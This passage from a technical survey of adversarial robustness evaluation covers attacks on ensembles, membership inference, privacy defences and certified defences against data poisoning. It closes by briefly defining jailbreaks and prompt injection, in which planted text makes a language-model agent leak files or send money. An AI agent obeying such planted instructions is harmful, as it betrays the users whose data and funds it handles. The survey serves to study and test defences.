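For a single network, the best combination had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The averages over all the settings in the earlier experiments were 92%, 8% and 28%. The gain was therefore 43 points under the transfer attack but only two under the query attack. Comparing the best of 100 combinations with an average favours the search, but chance can't explain a gain of 43 points.

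Adversarial training did much better. An adversarially trained network with 86% clean accuracy scored 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack. It could take up to 40 GPU hours to train, whereas the tuned networks needed an average of 41 epochs of ordinary training. This comparison leaves out the 100 combinations tried in the search.

### What the black-box tests leave open

Zimmer and Karame did not run a white-box attack, but their results still limit how well these networks could do against one, because a network's true robust accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under any attack tried. The single network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 scored 48% under the transfer attack but 13% under the query attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 13%, give or take sampling error. At the default learning rate, the transfer attack alone shows that true robust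 accuracy is about zero.

The lower limit could be zero in every case. An attacker with the weights doesn't need a substitute, and has much better information about the gradient than 500 queries provide. A low learning rate might even help such an attacker if it makes the loss more sharply curved.

The transfer results also depend on the substitutes having default settings. An attacker who knows about the defence would train some substitutes with a low learning rate and separate data. The obvious next step is to test whether those substitutes' gradients would resemble the target's more closely. Until someone does, the 66% figure shows protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

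### More data, synthetic images and larger models

The largest measured gains in robustness have come from adding training data to adversarial training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the image generator earlier researchers had used with a newer diffusion model, which produced more realistic training images in about 20 steps. Their models ranked first on *RobustBench* without any external dataset. The best CIFAR-10 model had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

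Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the results with formulas such as

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $A$ and $\alpha$ describe the benefit of a larger model, and $B$ and $\beta$ the benefit of more data. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$.

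With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase the model and the dataset at about the same rate, so four times the computation should allow roughly twice as many parameters and twice as many images. The formulas also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A developer who wants a model that takes less computation to run could halve its size and compensate with about 10% more training computation.

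The best model the researchers trained using these formulas reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024, and 93.68% on unattacked images. Another, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. Training the best model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers estimated that matching human performance, about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading processors of the time busy for 3,000 years. The estimate assumes the training methods of 2024 and extrapolates to nearly a billion times as much computation as the best model used.

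Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked for attacked images that no longer fit their labels. They rejected 727 of the 2,629 images that the best model got wrong, and excluding these raised the model's score to 79.49%. They checked only images the model got wrong, so the correction could only raise its score.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues point out that large synthetic training sets can closely resemble the test images in the features a network uses, which could inflate robustness scores. A developer can check for this by testing the model on newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object. If its advantage over a model trained without synthetic data shrinks, part of the benchmark gain came from the resemblance.

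### The best current figures

As of July 2026, the same method held all four records in the comparison by Bunzel. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the best adversarially trained models and added a step before each activation function, without retraining them:

| Test and budget | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack after | Clean accuracy after | Best undefended model, clean |
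|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The step comes from a penalty on small variations around a feature's average. For each channel of a layer, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images, then replaces any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean with the mean itself. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean carry little information about the class, so removing these small variations reduces the attacker's influence while lowering clean accuracy only slightly.

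However, the step also has a gradient of zero inside that range and a jump at each edge, much like the rounding classifier. The developers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the highest measured robustness while keeping clean accuracy nearly unchanged. This favours values that protect the network, but also values that only hide its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, but it does not substitute other gradients for the missing ones.

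A simple test for masking would be to attack the original model, which has the same weights, and run the resulting images through the modified one. A stronger test would attack the modified model while treating the step's derivative as 1. Even if the whole gain turned out to be masking, the best CIFAR-10 figure would fall by only 1.6 points, to 73.71%.

How much less accurate robust models are on clean images depends on which undefended models they are compared with. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models in Bunzel's study were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model, but 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models with the same architecture.

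On CIFAR-100, the average gap to undefended models with exactly the same architecture was 14.0 points, or 17.5 with approximate matches included. The larger figure looks unreliable because it relies on an accuracy of 95.34% for the undefended counterpart of the CIFAR-100 record holder. That is the same network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier test.

Clean accuracy has risen along with robustness over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, as models grew and training improved. Developers can therefore use more computation to recover some of the accuracy lost in making a model robust.

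On ImageNet, researchers have also reported higher scores than the 62.12% in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a giant vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of web images, and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% in the table, the new score was about 71%. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues used larger models and synthetic images to reach 71.54% under AutoAttack, and had to control oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting.

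These are the highest ImageNet figures so far, if both used the standard budget of 4/255. They aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's study used no additional training data.

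## What tests of ensembles have found

The case for an ensemble is that an attacker who fools one model still has to fool the others. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 20% of images, and that fooling one model has no bearing on whether it fools the next. If the models decide by majority vote, the attack has to fool at least two of them, which happens with probability

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.096+0.008=10.4\%.$$

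The vote's failure rate is 5.8% with five models and 1.2% with eleven. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that this rate falls exponentially as the number of independent models grows.

The calculation favours voting only if each model withstands the attack more than half the time. If the attack fools each of three models on 60% of images, it fools the majority on 64.8%, so the ensemble is easier to fool than a single model. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes are independent. If the attack fools either all three models or none of them on each of half the images, and fools them independently on the rest, the 10.4% rises to 15.2%.

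### Why the models fail together

Networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. This is why, in the 2014 experiments, attacking one member of the twelve-network ensemble worked almost as well as attacking all twelve.

Attackers can also look for images on which the models fail together. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks built on several substitute models. Their theory, which they tested on 54 models, implies that using more substitutes, and more varied ones, makes adversarial examples more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Variety, which developers want in an ensemble, is therefore useful to attackers too.

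An attacker who has the weights can attack the vote directly, so a test that attacks only one member of an ensemble can overstate its robustness. For example, an ensemble could have three copies of the linear classifier from the first section, with the signs of the weights drawn separately for each copy, that all agree on the score of any unaltered image. An attack on one copy moves its score by 0.96 but hardly moves the other two, so the vote never changes and robust accuracy appears to be 100%.

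A better attack gives each colour value the sign that works against at least two of the copies. The sign then works against each copy at 75% of the colour values, and the copy's score moves by 0.48. With scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero, robust accuracy is 52%. A single copy has a robust accuracy of zero, so the ensemble gives some protection, but only about half as much as the first attack suggests. This protection also relies on models that have unrelated weights and still agree on every image, which is hard to achieve in training.

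### Training the members to differ

Several methods add a term to the training loss to make the members less alike. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which works on the members' predictions. For each image, ADP takes the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong classes, scales that list to length 1, and makes it a column of a matrix $M$. The diversity is

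$$D=\det(M^{\mathsf T}M),$$

the squared volume that the columns span. For two members it equals $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists. If both members think a cat picture might be a dog and nothing else, $D=0$. If one leans towards "dog" and the other towards "truck", $D=1$, and a change that pushes the first member towards "dog" should have less effect on the second.

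Training rewards $\alpha H+\beta\log D$, where $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Without $H$, the best solution has every member give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no wrong predictions to diversify.

Gradient alignment loss (GAL) works on the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of the members' losses with respect to the image. It reduces their cosine similarity,

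$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains, ensemble members whose gradients point in the same direction probably share more adversarial examples. TRS, another method that reduces this similarity, adds a penalty to keep each member's loss smooth. DVERGE instead trains each member to correctly classify adversarial examples built against the other members.

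Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, showed that computing the diversity that matters under attack is NP-hard even for two networks, so no efficient method is known. They used an approximation instead. In it, the ensemble's loss under attack equals the members' average loss under attack minus three kinds of diversity: in the predictions, in the gradients, and in a combination of the two. The cosine between gradients captures only part of this diversity because it ignores their size. In one of their examples, two ensembles have the same average cosine and the same average member loss, but an attacker can raise the loss of one to 8 and the other to only about 7.2.

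### Attacking the diverse ensembles

ADP's developers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack for their strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that at a budget of 0.02 the ensemble had apparently beaten a leading adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD had also been less effective than an almost identical attack without a random start. Both results suggested that the attacks, which used ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, had stopped too early.

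| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. But most of the fall came from running ordinary PGD properly.

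Other diverse ensembles need an attack that accounts for the separate members. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA* (2022), identified two obstacles to attacking them. These ensembles usually average the members' probabilities, so a very confident member contributes almost no gradient. The members' gradients also point in different directions and partly cancel when the attack adds them up.

At each step, MORA gives more weight to the members whose answers are easiest to change. Let $p$ be a member's probability for the correct class and $q$ its highest probability for a wrong one. When the ensemble averages probabilities, the weight is proportional to $q(1+p-q)$, and it drops to zero once that member misclassifies the input. A member with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$ gets 0.39, while one with $p=0.99$ and $q=0.005$ gets 0.01. MORA also rescales the logits so that extreme values don't make the gradient vanish.

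These results are for ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10, again at a budget of 0.01. The earlier figures come from the developers or, for TRS, from a reproduction by Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Earlier figure | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.48% | 20.20% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| GAL | 92.45% | 56.31% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS | 73.01% | 23.64% | 16.51% | 15.64% |
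| DVERGE | 91.65% | 59.63% | 56.71% | 55.57% |

AutoAttack overstated GAL's robustness by 10 points, far more than its usual error on single adversarially trained networks. DVERGE held up well with eight members, but with three, its accuracy fell from a reported 47.42% to 25.26%. Results also depend heavily on the perturbation budget. At 0.02, still below the usual budget, most of the ensembles in the study had robust accuracy at or near zero.

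An attacker can often fool an ensemble by fooling fewer than half of its members. When the ensemble averages probabilities, three of eight can be enough. If three members give "dog" 100% for a picture of a cat and the other five give "cat" 55% and "dog" 45%, the average for "dog" is 66%.

How an ensemble combines its members' outputs also affects its robustness and how hard it is to test. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble scored 60.49% under MORA when it added logits, 55.57% when it averaged probabilities and 46.10% when it took a majority vote. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of MORA when the ensemble added logits, but only within 3.94 points when it voted.

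### Combining weak defences

Some ensembles combine different kinds of defence instead of similar networks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They measured the ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needs, on up to 100 images per test.

One of these defences, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a blurred copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its developers reported 99.74% detection accuracy, but they tested it against attacks that ignored the detector. He and colleagues attacked the original and blurred versions together, kept only altered images that the detector accepted, and succeeded for every original image. On handwritten digits, their attack changed the image by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 for an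 attack on colour reduction alone.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined defence took a smaller change to the image than fooling colour reduction alone (0.60 against 0.95). An image that fools the combined defence will usually fool colour reduction alone too, so the attack on colour reduction alone was probably too weak to find the smallest change that would work.

The same researchers also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. This raised the change needed to fool the system from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Examples built against either of the two stronger detectors fooled the weakest one more than 90% of the time. They fooled the other strong detector 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which one they were built against. Stacked safeguards around language models can also share weaknesses, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026)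 analyses them as an ensemble.

Later designs did no better. One trained each network to answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes, then matched the answers to a code, much as error-correcting codes repair garbled messages. This is the ensemble whose accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 was a warning sign. Its paper reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031, but its implementation calculated the outputs in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the raw outputs, targeted each wrong class in turn from five starting points, and cut accuracy to below 5%.

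EMPIR takes a majority vote of one ordinary network and two that store their weights and activations with two or four bits. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so true robust accuracy at 0.1 is at most 1.5% on the same images.

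### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member for each query, so it takes no more computation to run than a single model. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a version with two networks, the first trained with ordinary adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples built against the first. This ensemble seemed to add about 15 points of robust accuracy.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the attack behind this result was unsuitable because it averaged the members' losses, as Expectation over Transformation does. Suppose two linear classifiers each have a boundary 0.9 away from an image, in directions at right angles, and the attacker may move the image a distance of 1. The averaged attack moves diagonally, gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary, and fools neither classifier. Moving straight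 towards one boundary fools that classifier. If the ensemble picks each member half the time, this halves its accuracy on that image.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often. For each member, it adds a step towards that member's nearest decision boundary and keeps the step unless the ensemble's expected accuracy rises. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a randomised pair of small networks was 61.10% accurate under the averaged attack and 40.71% accurate under ARC. Accuracy rose to 62.95% when the averaged attack was given ten random restarts, which suggests that a higher average loss did not mean more mistakes.

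Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pair is less robust than its first member alone, which scored 45.66%. But that score was measured with PGD. The same network scored 42.36% under ARC, so the gap is under two points when both are tested with ARC. Under ARC, the pair was also slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but three points better on a collection of house numbers, so the claimed gain of 15 points did not hold on any dataset.

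They also tested random choice among three DVERGE networks. Accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. The later paper *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which random choice can help and proposes a training method based on them.

### Where ensembles help, and at what cost

Ensembles help most against attackers who lack the weights. Each of the three DVERGE networks kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples built using the other two, but examples built using the network itself fooled it every time. In Zimmer and Karame's tests, ensembles of networks trained on separate data gave the best combined protection against transfer and query attacks once the training settings were tuned. However, none of the attacker's substitute models imitated that training.

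Results from other fields are mixed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reviews work on network intrusion detectors, in which some ensembles were more robust than single models and others were not. *AdROD* (2026) reports an ensemble for detecting objects on the road that varies both the networks' weights and the way each network processes the image. An attack on stop signs succeeded 61.3% of the time when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the processing varied and 19.5% when both did. The developers measured these rates themselves, and the record of earlier diverse ensembles is a good reason to test this one with an independent attack.

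Ensembling adversarially trained networks gives a small but more believable gain in robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight small networks separately, each with about 62% robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack. Choosing among them at random added less than 3 percentage points. Adding members can also reduce robustness. When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles with a perturbation budget of 0.03, accuracy fell from 42.65% with three members to 39.35% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.78% to 86.69%.

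A fair test would compare eight small networks with one network that needs as much compute as all eight. The figures from Dbouk and Shanbhag allow only a rough comparison. Under the same ℓ2 budget, a single MobileNetV1, which has roughly a dozen times as many parameters as one small network, scored 66.39%, about 4 points above the small network. A ResNet-18, which is much larger still, scored 69.16%. These scores were measured with PGD rather than ARC, and the randomised ensemble has the advantage of running only one small network per image. Even so, a developer with enough compute to train eight networks should try one larger network first.

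## Design choices against data poisoning and privacy attacks

The tests described so far attack a finished model through its inputs. An attacker can also target the training data, either to corrupt it or to find out what is in it. For example, if the marketplace retrains its ivory filter on users' photographs, a seller could upload pictures chosen to spoil the next version. For these attacks, the tester specifies how many training records the attacker may add or change, or whose records the attacker wants to identify, rather than a perturbation budget. Testing also takes many training runs, because the tester has to show how the model would have differed if trained on other data.

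### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference can expose sensitive facts. For example, if a model was trained on patients with one disease, knowing that someone's record was in its training data reveals their diagnosis. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low, but some records are so easy that any model has low loss on them, even if it wasn't trained on them.

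Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allow for this by comparing the target with models trained with and without the record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. Train many "shadow models" on random samples of similar data, half of them including the record.
2. Take the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's label, and convert it to a score $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
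3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model and compute its score $s$.
5. Guess "member" if the ratio below exceeds a threshold.

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the scores for one record average 4 when models are trained on it and 1 when they aren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives the label a probability of 98.9%, then $s=4.5$ and the likelihood ratio is $e^6$, or about 400. For an easy record whose scores average 4.5 in both cases, with the same standard deviation, that probability gives a ratio of 1, so the attacker learns nothing about whether the record was in the training data.

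### Why average accuracy misleads

If an attack on 10,000 patients is certain to be right about ten of them and guesses at random for the rest, its expected accuracy is (10 + 4,995)/10,000 = 50.05%. Ten people lose their privacy, even though that accuracy looks harmless. An attack with a 50.05% chance of being right about each patient has the same expected accuracy but is useless.

Carlini and colleagues measure an attack's true-positive rate (the share of training examples it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other examples it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack was right 59.4% of the time but identified 0.0% of training examples at that false-positive rate. LiRA was right 63.8% of the time and identified 8.4%.

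### Five privacy defences under a stronger test

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that even this measure hides too much, because it still averages over all records. They imagine a "name and shame" model that reveals whether one person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. Adding more protected records can make this model look arbitrarily private, even though it still exposes that person.

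Real networks show the same pattern. Across 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was 4% over all images but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as an aeroplane without wings.

Training 20,000 networks for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. They trained 64 networks, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. The usual canary was an image with a random wrong label, since a network is unlikely to give that label confidently unless it has memorised the example.

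They tested five defences, tuning those with privacy settings for the most privacy at 88% accuracy or more:

- RelaxLoss is a regulariser that stops the training loss from falling below a set level, by reversing the gradient step when it does.
- HAMP trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order.
- SELENA trains an ensemble of 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network learns from their predictions, using for each record only the networks that did not train on it.
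- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels. The study used two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- Data-free distillation trains the final network on synthetic images, labelled by a network that saw the private data.

Two defences, HAMP and self-supervised learning, needed new attacks. HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores, so the attack on it used only whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image. The attack on self-supervised learning used the network's weights to compare its internal features for two altered copies of an image. Wrong labels don't affect those features, so the canaries for this attack were out-of-place images from ImageNet.

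Testing SELENA required new canaries, which were mislabelled images with a duplicate in the data. The networks that label the duplicate for the final network were not trained on it, but they may have been trained on the mislabelled copy, in which case they pass on its wrong label.

The baseline was DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's effect on the gradient and adds random noise. With enough noise, it provides differential privacy, a guarantee that for every record

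$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{B}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, $B$ is the privacy budget (usually written ε, but unrelated to the perturbation budget) and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $B=1$ limits the attacker to about 0.27%, while $B=8$ gives a limit above 100%, which is no limit at all.

The developers of the five defences had compared them only with versions of DP-SGD that had at most 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues added so little noise that $B$ was in the thousands or higher. This made the guarantee worthless, but the accuracy was now comparable. The last two columns give true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

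| Training method | Accuracy | LiRA, all records | Fitted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
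| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation looked the most private of the five defences on average but was the second worst for the canaries. At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed a tenth as many canaries as HAMP, the best of the five. SELENA's figure is close to 50% only because the duplicate was in the training data half the time. When the duplicate was always included, the attack identified 99.7% of the canaries.

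DP-SGD's advantage disappears near 92% accuracy, where SELENA is more accurate and less exposed. The comparison also uses a single dataset, and DP-SGD was tested only against standard LiRA, because no better attack on the finished model was known. A better attack could raise DP-SGD's measured exposure too, though it would have to be about ten times as effective to bring that exposure up to HAMP's level.

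### What has followed

The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts these criticisms and treats differential privacy as a reasonable defence when tuned for a practical trade-off with accuracy. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have instead overestimated LiRA's effectiveness by attacking overfitted networks. Their baseline CIFAR-10 network was only six percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss.

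More data augmentation, dropout and stronger weight decay cut LiRA's true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. Fine-tuning a different, pretrained network with similar regularisation lowered the true-positive rate to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%. Generic regularisers therefore reduce average membership leakage, although they did little against adversarial examples.

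Jebreel and colleagues also point out that members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might ask about. If a share $\pi$ are members, the share of the attacker's "member" guesses that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

If an attack flags 2.7% of training-set members and 0.1% of non-members, 96% of the people it flags are members when half of those tested are members, but only about 21% are when one in a hundred is. An attacker who can't calibrate the threshold on the target model may do worse, because thresholds taken from shadow models often gave more false positives than intended.

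But these true-positive rates are averages over all records, the measure that Aerni and colleagues criticised. For a record as exposed as their most vulnerable image, the same formula gives 91% even when only one person in a hundred is a member. The results therefore show that regularisation protects most records, but not whether it protects the most exposed ones. The obvious next test is to plant canaries in the training data of the well-regularised networks.

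### Does less dependence on the data mean more privacy?

In other privacy attacks, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data. In model inversion, for example, an attacker who has the weights of a face-recognition network uses them to generate a picture of someone the network has learned to recognise. Several defences are designed to prevent this by reducing information dependency, meaning how strongly the network's internal features depend on the training images.

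Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested that idea with three experiments in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. In the first two, they counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate network recognised the right person in it.

Retuning a defence called BiDO, which penalises a standard measure of dependency, cut that measure from 73.7 to 2.2 at the first set of features, but attack success rose from 78.0% to 81.5%. In a second test, a network was trained on images with 97.8% of their pixels deleted. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole images.

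Another experiment used shuffled labels, so the network could only memorise them. It got 99.6% of the training labels right, but the reconstructions no longer resembled the people in the photographs.

Torp and colleagues propose that reconstruction depends instead on which features the network uses. "Non-robust" features are patterns that help with classification but that people can't see and small changes to an image easily disturb. A network that relies on them gives the attacker little that looks like a face. Across 18 networks, a formula combining clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack at very small perturbation budgets explained about 93% of the variation in the success of reconstruction attacks.

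A correlation across 18 networks is limited evidence, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They slightly altered a picture of one person until the network identified it as another, then trained the network to give that second answer. This is the reverse of adversarial training. They trained five of ten networks this way, chosen at random. The average attack success rate was 6.5% for these five and 84% for the others, but the five were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

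The experiment is good evidence that the type of feature affects these inversion attacks, but it doesn't show that memorisation is harmless. The network with shuffled labels had learned thousands of mislabelled images, the kind of record that LiRA finds most easily, so it would probably be very vulnerable to membership inference. The main comparisons also use published inversion attacks rather than attacks fitted to each defence.

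### Ensembles with a proved limit on poisoning

An ensemble can give a guarantee against poisoning that does not depend on how good the attack is. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into $k$ separate parts, train one network on each, and take a vote. They assign each record to a part by a fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or removing one record changes only one part and at most one vote.

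If 30 of 50 networks predict "cat", 11 predict "dog" and the other nine predict something else, "cat" leads by 19 votes. Each poisoned record can turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead by two. After nine poisoned records, "cat" still wins by 21 to 20, but a tenth can reverse the result. In general, the number of poisoned records the ensemble can tolerate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Changing an existing record counts as two poisoned records, because it removes one record and adds another.

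More parts allow a larger lead, but each network then has less data to learn from:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned records tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

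On CIFAR-10, the ensemble protects against nine poisoned records out of 50,000, but it is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than a good ordinary network. If the attacker can change only labels, every network in the ensemble can learn features from all the images, without their labels. With the data split into 1,000 parts, the ensemble is then 89.0% accurate and, for half the test images, tolerates 392 changed training labels.

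The proof holds only if the networks share nothing that the attacker can influence. Levine and Feizi built on code that scaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set, so one poisoned record could have affected every network. They instead calculated the constants separately for each part of the set. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the records and fixed the random seeds.

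The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also adds a trigger pattern to the test image, as long as the trigger doesn't fool the ensemble without any poisoning (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the limits by using each record in several networks. Much larger gains may require networks that learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible limit when they use the most data-efficient learner.

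### When one protection weakens another

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks by guessing that an image was in the training set when the network was confident about it. The guesses were right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 74.9% for an adversarially trained one. Using the network's confidence on an adversarial version of each image raised accuracy against the adversarially trained network to 75.7%. All six of the defences against adversarial examples that they tested increased the risk of membership inference.

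They explain that adversarial training makes the network's answers stable around each training image, which gives that image more influence on the network, but the stability carries over poorly to new images. Their network classified 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. This is the overfitting that Rice and colleagues later studied, so stopping training early might reduce the leak as well as improve robustness.

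Song and colleagues measured average accuracy, which could hide what happens to individual records. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared each record's scores from models trained with and without that record. It too found that adversarial training increased leakage. The increase came largely from records that ordinary training does not memorise, while leakage from records that were already highly exposed changed little.

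Attackers can also combine poisoning with membership inference. In *Truth Serum* (2022), adding between one and 16 mislabelled copies of an image to the training data made it much easier to infer whether the original was there too, and poisoning increased leakage by a factor of 10 to 100. A partition ensemble's guarantee would not rule this out, because it covers only the ensemble's answer, not what the votes reveal about the training data.

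## Testing language models and the agents built on them

Attacks on language models are usually text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model reads. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment services, because a planted instruction can make them leak a file or send money.

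### What changes when the input is text

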